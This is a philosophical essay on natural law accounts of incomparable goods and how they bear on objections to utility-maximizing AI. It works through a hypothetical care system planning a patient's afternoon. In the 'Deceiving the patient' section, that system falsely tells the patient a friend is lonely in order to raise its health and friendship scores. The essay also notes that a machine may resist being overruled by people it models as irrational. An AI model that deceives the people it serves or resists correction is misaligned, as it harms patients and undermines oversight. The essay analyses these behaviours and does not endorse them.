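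Shea objects that these priorities cover very few of the comparisons people make, and that they themselves need explaining. Natural law theory is supposed to derive moral norms from goods, so it is odd to explain an order among goods by appealing to a moral norm. He also thinks this reply changes the subject, which seems to me its most serious problem. Someone who reads the paper and never calls the old friend may not have done anything wrong, but the judgement was that their life would have gone better if they had called.

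Finnis's other reply does concern how well a life goes. He thinks that each basic good can reasonably seem the most important when someone focuses on it. A scholar who devotes a life to truth gives knowledge priority, but this changes the scholar, not the value of knowledge. Wallin (2012), in *John Finnis's Natural Law Theory and a Critique of the Incommensurable Nature*, reports Russell Hittinger's objection that this proves nothing about the goods. Life may seem the greatest value to a drowning person, but it doesn't follow that the goods have no objective order. Mark Murphy, another natural law theorist, adds that if people can order the goods for themselves, the lack of a common unit can't make an objective order incoherent. Both points are correct, but they show only that such an order is possible.

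Shea gives two arguments that personal plans can't explain all of our rankings of goods. The first is that infants have no plans, yet parents know that an infant's physical and cognitive development matters more than its aesthetic experience. The second is that people judge plans partly by how those plans rank goods. Shea's examples are a workaholic who hardly sees his family and someone so devoted to diet and exercise that she neglects all serious intellectual activity.

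The workaholic is not a clear case, because Finnis can say that he wrongs his family. The fitness enthusiast wrongs nobody, but her plan is less obviously defective, since many people admire athletes who live like this. The infant is a better example, though a new natural lawyer could still say that health and basic understanding come first because the child will need them to appreciate beauty later.

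### The golfer and the drowning child

The legal philosopher R. George Wright argued that if goods are incomparable, there is ordinarily no conclusive moral reason to interrupt a cup of coffee in order to save a friend from a painful accidental death. Robert George (1992) replied that choices between incomparable goods can still have right and wrong answers. His example is a golfer who sees a child drowning in a water hazard and can save the child without risk by giving up an hour's play. George agrees that the golfer must save the child. In his view, the golfer's reason to keep playing is defeated by the Golden Rule, not by life being a weightier good than play.

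George also thinks that a hierarchy of goods would give bad guidance. If life outranks play, it is hard to see why anyone may play golf when they could be saving lives in a distant famine. If the hierarchy doesn't require people to give up golf, they can't use it to work out when life comes first.

Shea's second argument for comparability is about how people resolve moral conflicts like the golfer's. Suppose I have promised to help a friend move house, and on the way there I learn that my son has been badly hurt and must go to hospital. I should break the promise. Shea thinks this is partly because my son's health matters more than the goods at stake in the move. He claims only that the best explanation of some of these verdicts includes a comparison of goods, not that such a comparison is ever enough to settle what to do or that every conflict requires one.

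Shea thinks this is true even when the explanation starts from the Golden Rule. Suppose the child isn't drowning but wants the golfer to come for a swim because it would be more fun with two. The Golden Rule doesn't require the golfer to abandon the game for that. Shea concludes that people apply the rule by comparing what each person stands to lose.

George could answer, as Finnis does, that we judge by our feelings which burdens are too great to accept, and nearly everyone would mind drowning more than swimming alone. But a golfer might sincerely prefer drowning to having a stranger interrupt a round to save him. If the Golden Rule depends on his feelings, he may keep playing while the child drowns. Appealing to the customs of his community wouldn't help if its other members shared his feelings. Most of us would still think that he should save the child, and the natural explanation is that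 the child's life matters more than an hour of golf, however he feels about it.

The famine remains a problem for anyone who ranks life above play. McInerny answers that leisure contributes to the common good, as a soldier's leave helps an army, so people don't have to give it up whenever they could pursue a higher good. An individual good must give way only when a necessary part of the common good is in danger, such as a fellow citizen's life. This explains why golf is usually permissible. But some fellow citizen's life is always in danger somewhere, so McInerny still has to explain why the golfer must save this child and may ignore the others. Shea has more ways to answer, because he also lets the agent's circumstances, relationships and abilities affect the verdict.

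### A coffee house and a marriage

The University at Buffalo's *Sanctity of Life and Future of Value Arguments* (2024) is an online discussion of a paper by Tollefsen. One participant, Stephen K, objects that if goods are incomparable, a lifelong marriage or friendship is no better than a thirty-second conversation in a coffee house.

New natural lawyers have a good reply about friendship. The lifelong friendship and the conversation are both instances of friendship, and one is much fuller than the other. According to McInerny, George accepts that a fuller realization of a good is preferable to a meagre one. Another participant in the discussion points out that Finnis similarly thinks it is normally better to understand his book than to know how many words it contains.

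Marriage is a harder case because later versions of the new natural law list count it as a basic good of its own. The marriage and the conversation are then instances of different goods, so a rule about fuller and meagre instances of one good doesn't apply to them. It would be very strange if a lifelong marriage stopped being better than a brief conversation because philosophers had reclassified it.

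In the same discussion, David H suggests that Tollefsen could appeal to vocation. On his account, Michael Jordan had good reason to practise basketball rather than poetry because it suited the story of his life, not because basketball is a greater good. Stephen K replies that this reason must concern either what is right or what is good. If it concerns what is right, it has no bearing on which option is better. If it concerns what is good, in that basketball made Jordan's life better, then the defender of incomparability has compared the goods.

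A defender could say that the reason comes from a commitment Jordan had made, which is neither a moral duty nor a ranking of goods. That reply might work for basketball, but someone who has not yet decided whether to marry has no such commitment, and can already see that a good marriage would add more to their life than a chat over coffee.

### Ranking without maximizing

Jim D, another participant, asks how natural lawyers could rank goods and still forbid intentionally destroying a lower one. He suggests that even a lower good has a unique value that a higher one can't simply outweigh. But uniqueness alone doesn't justify the prohibition, because a loss can be irreplaceable and still be worth accepting, as Griffin's example of the parent who moves abroad shows.

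Classical natural lawyers can start from the lack of a common unit, which Oderberg and McInerny both think rules out maximizing but not comparative judgements. Koons gives a more exact reason, which is that consequentialists have to weigh risks in nearly every choice and a ranking alone isn't enough for that. A hierarchy of goods also doesn't provide a way to add them up across persons. Someone can rank knowledge above play without saying how much knowledge for one person would make up for the lost play of twenty others.

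This rules out Bentham's sum, but it doesn't protect the one person whose death would save five. Suppose the results are certain and the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which of the six people die. Then the death of the one is exactly as bad as the death of any one of the five, and letting the five die adds four deaths. We can rank the outcomes without a unit, using only dominance and the assumption that the six count equally. Finnis would reject that assumption, because he denies that anyone can weigh persons against one another. Shea can't reject it as easily, because he compares the child's loss with the golfer's.

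The problem doesn't depend on numbers, since if a life matters more than a leg, a surgeon might argue for cutting off one unwilling person's leg to save one other person. McInerny's principle that individual goods give way to the common good makes the problem more pressing, because a government could use it to justify killing an innocent person for the sake of public order. Koons quotes Aquinas's example of a man who risks his *own* life for his country, but that a person may do this doesn't imply that others may sacrifice him.

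So a theory that ranks goods must also rule out some acts regardless of their consequences. Oderberg distinguishes leaving a good unpursued from attacking it. A hermit may give up most of family life and friendship for prayer, but may not be cruel to family or friends. Oderberg doesn't rule out all harm, since he allows lethal force against a rapist, though not against someone stealing a purse. Shea similarly says that whether an act is right depends partly on its nature and the agent's intention, so comparing goods is never enough to decide whether it is right.

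An agent who accepts such exclusions can first set aside the forbidden acts and then use the ranking to choose among the rest. This would make sense even if every outcome had an exact value on a common scale, so it doesn't depend on incomparability, or even on the lack of a common unit.

The exclusions still need a justification, and Koons mentions three that don't rely on incomparability: the plausibility of the prohibitions themselves, John Rawls's point that persons are distinct, and Bernard Williams's defence of personal integrity. Rawls's point is especially relevant to the surgeon, because the person who loses a leg gets nothing in return when someone else survives. Koons also thinks the burden of proof is on consequentialists, who must explain why aiming at the best results should be enough to free an act from all moral fault.

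A drawback of this answer is that classical natural lawyers may have to admit that refusing to kill one person leads to a worse outcome, while insisting that the killing would still be wrong. New natural lawyers can deny that the outcome is worse, but they too need a separate moral premise to forbid the killing.

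## Which premise the case against a maximizing AI needs

The natural law arguments against maximizing are about human choices, but someone could easily turn them against an AI system built to score every outcome and bring about the one with the highest score. The case would go roughly like this:

1. A maximizing system ranks all outcomes by a single score.
2. The basic human goods are irreducibly plural.
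3. Instances of different basic goods are incomparable, so no single score ranks them correctly.
4. So the system misrepresents what is good for people.
5. Because it responds only to the total, it will sacrifice one good, or one person, whenever that raises the total.

This argument as a whole is a reconstruction. Finnis makes the claim about incomparability for human choosers, and the norm against intentional damage underlies the worry about sacrifice. The writers on AI who come closest to the argument each make only part of it.

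### Who says this about AI

*Alignment to What?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, is about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act according to human values. It holds that health, social bonds and meaningful work are good for humans because of the kind of being a human is, not because a culture prefers them. This sounds much like natural law. The post objects to giving a system a set of values as its target because someone would first have to list and rank human goods, but these goods are plural and people dispute their ranking. A disputed ranking may still be correct, so this objection does not yet amount to a claim that the goods are incomparable.

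*Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, which summarizes a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, describes incommensurable values as so different in kind that no single metric can meaningfully compare them, and suggests that they may be a critical stumbling block for alignment. But goods that differ in kind can still be comparable, as Chang's example of Talentlessi shows. A care robot that had to choose between saving a patient's life and finishing the patient's crossword would have an easy choice, even though the two goods are very different.

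One Catholic complaint about AI is nearly the reverse of the new natural law worry. In OSV News' *Can AI be a tool for virtue?*, Father Gové, who represents the Holy See on AI matters at the Council of Europe, says that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has "no hierarchy of goods" because its guidelines don't commit to any ethical framework. A classical natural lawyer could share this complaint, but Finnis would have to say that there is no ranking of the basic goods to supply. The article also reports the worry that people's prudence will weaken if AI replaces their practical judgment. That would be a reason for concern even if health were the only good and a machine could measure it perfectly.

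### From Berlin to "no utility function"

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives a fuller argument, drawn from Berlin rather than natural law. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and so ranks them all in a single order. Spizzirri says value pluralism denies that such an order exists, and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Anyone who tries to write one must weight the values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting orders as the context changes, or leave some values out.

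This inference conflates the lack of a common measure with incomparability. Spizzirri describes Berlin's view as the claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. But lexical priority ranks every option without a common measure, so values can lack one and still be ranked. Real numbers can't reproduce a lexical ranking of goods that vary continuously, so Spizzirri's conclusion would be true in that case, even though the goods can be ranked. To reach the conclusion in general, Spizzirri needs incomparability, which Berlin seems to have accepted only for some conflicts.

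Spizzirri also thinks Berlin's deepest point is that there are no correct weights. Berlin and Williams could agree that no weights are correct in general and still think people can reason about which value should prevail in a particular case. Spizzirri points out that no weighting of free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy would let a content moderation system resolve every conflict without sacrificing something that matters. But a correct decision can also sacrifice something that matters, as Berlin said of giving up liberty for the sake of justice.

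Spizzirri similarly objects to Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. The objection is that "Be helpful and harmless" only states a conflict, and nobody can derive from it what to do when a helpful answer would be dangerous. But Berlin and Williams denied that a judgement has to follow from a general rule to be reasonable.

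A ranking that changes with the context can still be consistent. If the description of each outcome includes whether a city is under siege, a single function can rank liberty above security in peacetime and below it during a siege, though someone would still have to compare peacetime outcomes with siege outcomes. So Berlin's pluralism makes a utility function for human values hard to write, but doesn't show that one is impossible.

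### Planning an afternoon

Suppose a care system is planning the afternoon of a patient recovering from a fall, and gives each plan a pair of scores, the first for health and the second for friendship. Plan P, a session of exercises with a little company, scores (3, 1). Plan Q, a long visit from an old friend, scores (1, 3). Plan R, an afternoon of television in the day room, scores (1, 1).

The system picks P with a fixed weight of 0.6 on health and Q with a weight of 0.4. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, a system that uses the whole range would return both P and Q and drop R, which ranks last at every weight in it.

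If the goods are incomparable in this way, the system would be wrong to report that P is the best afternoon. But it can still search thousands of plans and discard every plan that some other plan beats, which is maximizing in Sen's weaker sense.

A new natural lawyer might object to P's health score of 3 even if health were the only good at stake. The exercises may improve the patient's balance but leave them too sore to sleep, and new natural lawyers hold, in a passage that Koons quotes, that two options can be incomparable even when both serve the same basic good. The 3 may also be an average over dry and rainy weather, and averaging makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between health scores are meaningful.

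### Several utilities instead of one

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how a system could learn to return a list like P and Q. It uses assistance games, in which a machine must serve a person's preferences but can learn them only from the person's choices. The usual version assumes the person has one utility function. The paper's version also allows several, and lets the person keep more than one option.

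In one example, a person has two utilities. Given options that score (9.1, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05), they keep both, because each is better on one utility. Given options that score (9.47, 3.05) and (7.25, 1.79), they keep only the first, which is better on both. From 100 such choices, the system inferred a pair of utilities that would lead to the same choices.

They describe two rules for making the list. One keeps an option unless another option beats it on every utility. The other keeps an option only if it is best on at least one utility. The two rules can disagree about compromises. Suppose that plan T combines some gentle exercise with a short visit and scores (1.9, 1.9), and that we treat the scores at the two extreme weights as the two utilities:

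| Plan | Health, friendship | Score if health has a weight of 0.4 | Score if health has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: exercises | (3, 1) | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Q: long visit | (1, 3) | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| R: television | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| T: some of each | (1.9, 1.9) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The more permissive rule keeps T because no plan beats it on both utilities, but the stricter rule drops it because it is best on neither. Many patients would want some of each, which makes the permissive rule more attractive here. Either rule lets the system work in batches. If it shortlists plans from the first hundred, then applies the rule again to that shortlist plus the next hundred, it gets the same list as if it had considered all the plans at once.

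An AI system that can't represent incomparability may also defer to people less than it should. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and making them choose one. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who finds the answers incomparable may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a machine that assumes a single utility function will model this as irrationality. In an assistance game, a machine has less incentive to let a person overrule it if it models the person as irrational and is too certain about what they want.

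Spizzirri accepts that a system can keep a list of unbeaten options, but replies that it must still act on one of them, whether by using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a human. According to Spizzirri, a hidden weighting brings back the common measure, an arbitrary choice gives up the claim to be aligned, and asking a human every time is impractical and treats what people happen to prefer as if it showed what is good.

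But picking P from the list does not commit anyone to saying that P is better. If P and Q are both good afternoons and neither is better, a coin toss between them respects the patient's good as well as any other method, and it never selects R. The system could also ask the patient. They are entitled to choose how to spend their own afternoon, so their answer doesn't have to be evidence that the exercises are better for them. New natural lawyers should find this agreeable, since they let feelings and commitments settle choices between incomparable goods. Spizzirri's point about practicality is stronger for a system that makes millions of decisions an hour.

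### Looking for a better plan

Sometimes the system can avoid the choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proposes describing the options in more detail before weighing them. In its main example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, and each thinks that any gain for the other is a loss for themselves. Once they think about what they want it for, they see that the arborist can have the seeds and the baker the rind.

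The same can happen when one person's goods conflict. Suppose the long visit could take two forms, and its score of (1, 3) was the average of both. A slow walk with the friend scores (3, 4), while a large lunch and a bottle of wine with the friend scores (−1, 2). The walk is as good for the patient's health as the exercises and much better for friendship, so it dominates P, and the system can recommend it without weighing health against friendship.

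London and Mohseni prove that looking more closely has some chance of revealing an option like this, provided the person's uncertainty leaves room for one. They conclude that pluralism need not lead to paralysis. That seems right, but when no such option turns up, the system is left with P and Q.

### Deceiving the patient

A search for plans that do better on every score may also find plans that nobody should carry out. Suppose the patient doesn't feel like going out, and the system falsely tells them that the friend is lonely and has begged for their company. The two go for a long walk and both enjoy it. This plan, D, scores (4, 4).

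D is better than P, Q, R and T for both health and friendship, the two goods that the system scores. Pluralism therefore doesn't count against D, and neither does incomparability, because even new natural lawyers accept that one option can dominate another.

The scores may leave out a harm, so we can add a third score for honest dealing, on which the honest plans get 0 and D gets −2. D then no longer dominates P. But if honesty is incomparable with health and friendship, P doesn't beat D either. D is still unbeaten, so a rule that allows any unbeaten option allows the lie. Incomparability makes the objection weaker here, because someone who thinks these goods can be compared could say that the lie is bad enough to make D worse than P.

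Even a heavy weight on honesty would not prohibit dishonesty, because a large enough benefit to health could outweigh it. Lexical priority would come closer to a prohibition. Benavoli and colleagues use it to make sure that an AI system obeys an instruction to shut down. They rank obeying the instruction above the system's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks can make up for ignoring it. If honesty had the same priority, D would rank below every honest plan.

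Even then, the system's behavior depends heavily on what it ranks. If it gives priority to minimizing the total number of lies, it will lie to the patient once to stop the family from lying twice. To rule that out, the ranking has to put the system's own lie at the bottom, whatever the lie would prevent. Such a ranking is possible, but it restates a prohibition we already accept without justifying it.

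The case against D therefore depends on the premise that certain acts are wrong even when they have the best results. A new natural lawyer could say that the system's designers intend damage to a basic good, such as the patient's knowledge or harmony with other people. A classical natural lawyer could say that a lie is wrong because of the kind of act it is. Neither has to deny that P and Q can be compared.

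Robert George connects the two ideas more closely. According to *Ethics Without God?*, a paper from the Jacques Maritain Center, he thinks the respect we owe to incommensurable basic goods itself generates the principles that guide our choices. But D makes this hard to accept, because respect for the patient's knowledge would be just as good a reason not to lie to them if knowledge ranked above or below friendship.

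The missing score also raises the problem of who decides what the system counts as a harm. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that AI systems can represent many people's values and still fix the categories in advance, so that people can dispute a system's verdicts but not the categories it uses. In one project on images of public spaces, participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. The training method then used majority votes to turn judgements on these criteria into preferences between pairs of images. Many comparisons remained neutral, and Mushkani suggests that some may reflect balanced trade-offs or disagreement that nobody should force into a preference.

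Mushkani accepts that every system has to simplify. The simplification is acceptable when its scope is limited, its designers explain it and record dissent, and the people it affects can appeal. These are sensible conditions for a care system whether it uses one score or several, because a system with separate scores for health and friendship can miss the lie as easily as one with a single total. Pluralism helps a little, because someone who believes in many goods has more reason to ask whether the list is complete.

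### Taking away each premise

Suppose first that pluralism is false and that health is the only good. The system has to divide a carer's time among three patients. An equal division gives each patient 2 units of health, for a total of 6. Another division gives two patients 4 units each and the third nothing, for a total of 8. If the system maximizes total health, it will neglect the third patient. The worry about sacrificing one person for a higher total therefore doesn't depend on there being several goods.

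It doesn't follow from maximizing alone either. If the system adds the square roots of the patients' scores, the equal division gets about 4.2 and the other gets 4, so the system chooses equality. Both systems maximize a score, but only one of them neglects the third patient. The objection is to a particular way of adding across persons, and it needs a principle of fair distribution, or the view that persons are not interchangeable. (Neither way of adding would rule out killing one patient to save several others. That takes a prohibition.)

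The complaint that a maximizing AI treats different goods as if one could replace another depends on pluralism. If a patient does exercises and misses a friend's visit, no amount of extra health can replace the friend's company. But this doesn't show that the exercises were the wrong choice, since an irreplaceable loss can still be worth accepting.

Now suppose there are several goods whose instances can be compared, as Shea thinks many can. The exercises may then be better for this patient than the visit, in which case a system that ranks them higher is right. A critic could no longer say that every ranking misrepresents the patient's good, and would have to show that this system's ranking is wrong. The critic could still object that a ranking of one patient's afternoons doesn't show how much exercise for one patient makes up for another patient's missed visit. Comparability would not affect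 the prohibition on lying to the patient.

| Objection to the system | Does it need plural goods? | Does it need incomparability? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports that P is best when neither P nor Q is better | No | Yes, unless P and Q are equal or on a par | Nothing |
| It treats friendship as replaceable by health | Yes | No | A reason to think the system treats them this way |
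| It adds up different patients' benefits | No | No | Doubt that the benefits share a unit |
| It neglects one patient for the sake of a total | No | No | A principle about persons or fairness |
| It lies to the patient for their own good | No | No | A prohibition on the act |

### A score as a record of a decision

A defender of maximizing can say that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what the score is for. Suppose a hospital committee chooses a weight of 0.6 on health after talking to patients, and no member thinks any fact about value makes 0.6 correct. A plan's score of 2.2 then reflects how the committee decided to make such choices. Because the score doesn't measure an amount of anything in the afternoon, the system doesn't misrepresent how much good there is.

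This is a strong reply, and new natural lawyers should accept much of it. Finnis lets communities settle by custom how much road risk to accept, even though he thinks reason doesn't pick out one answer. A hospital could presumably adopt a weight for planning afternoons in the same way. Finnis would add that the committee members should be willing to have the same weight applied to their own care.

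A natural lawyer can answer that the defence covers only weights that someone has chosen, whereas many systems infer what people value from what they do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a preference ordering represents what people choose but not why. Someone who puts a career before relationships has the same preference ordering whether they are ambitious or under social pressure. Similarly, if patients usually choose exercises because their families nag them, a system might infer a weight of 0.6 on health that neither the patients nor the hospital decided on. The defender then can't say that the score merely records a decision.

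The natural lawyer could also argue that some weights are wrong to use even if we can construct them. London and Mohseni mention ethical theories on which a common measure is possible but morally impermissible, such as the Kantian view that treating people as if they had a price violates their dignity. This would be a good objection to a system that traded one patient's life against the comfort of many others. It is much harder to see how weighing a patient's exercises against a visit from a friend violates that patient's dignity. The objection would also apply even if life were the only good, so it makes the case against maximizing depend on a view about persons.

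Finally, the committee chose its weight for ordinary afternoons. In giving health 0.6, it didn't authorize the system to lie whenever lying would raise the score. The defender can agree and say that the system should consider only honest plans. The system would still maximize a score, but within limits that the score doesn't set, and a natural lawyer of either school could accept such a system for many purposes.

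### Whether AI systems are maximizers

The argument also assumes that some AI systems maximize. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 87% of the papers used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly, and 90% treated values as measurable. They also found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 79% did not define values.

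Smart and colleagues infer that this framework commits researchers to monism. But a utility function can represent a ranking that depends on many goods, so using one doesn't commit anyone to believing in only one good. They also describe the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values as ultimately monist, because it resolves conflicts between values through a hierarchy of importance. By that standard, Thomists who rank knowledge above play would be monists too. The people who classified the papers agreed 84% of the time about whether a paper used utility maximization, but only 54% of the time about whether it was monist or pluralist. The survey is good evidence that single scores are common in this research, but weak evidence that the researchers believe in a single good.

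Developers also use many of the scores to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The finished model need not calculate scores or aim at high ones, just as a nurse whose school selected students by exam marks need not care about marks. Spizzirri says that the "genuine operative value" of a model trained this way is its performance on the score. That may be true of some models, but the training method doesn't establish it. Better evidence would come from how a model behaves when the answer that would score higher is worse for the patient.

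Some evidence suggests that language models behave like maximizers. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), whom Smart and colleagues quote, report that as models become more capable, their choices fit the axioms of utility theory better, so we can describe them as maximizing a utility function. Smart and colleagues ask whether this is surprising, given how developers train the models. But this description requires only that the choices are consistent enough for us to assign each option a number. It doesn't show that the model adds anything up, or that it treats health and friendship as one good.

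The small-improvement argument suggests a test of whether a care system treats P and Q as incomparable. Suppose it chooses each about half the time. If it treats them as exactly equal, raising P from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1) should make it choose P every time. If it treats them as incomparable, it may still choose either. But a system that ranks the two plans and sometimes makes random errors could also still choose either, so forced choices may not distinguish incomparability from noise in a machine any better than they do in people. Letting the system answer that both plans are acceptable would help.
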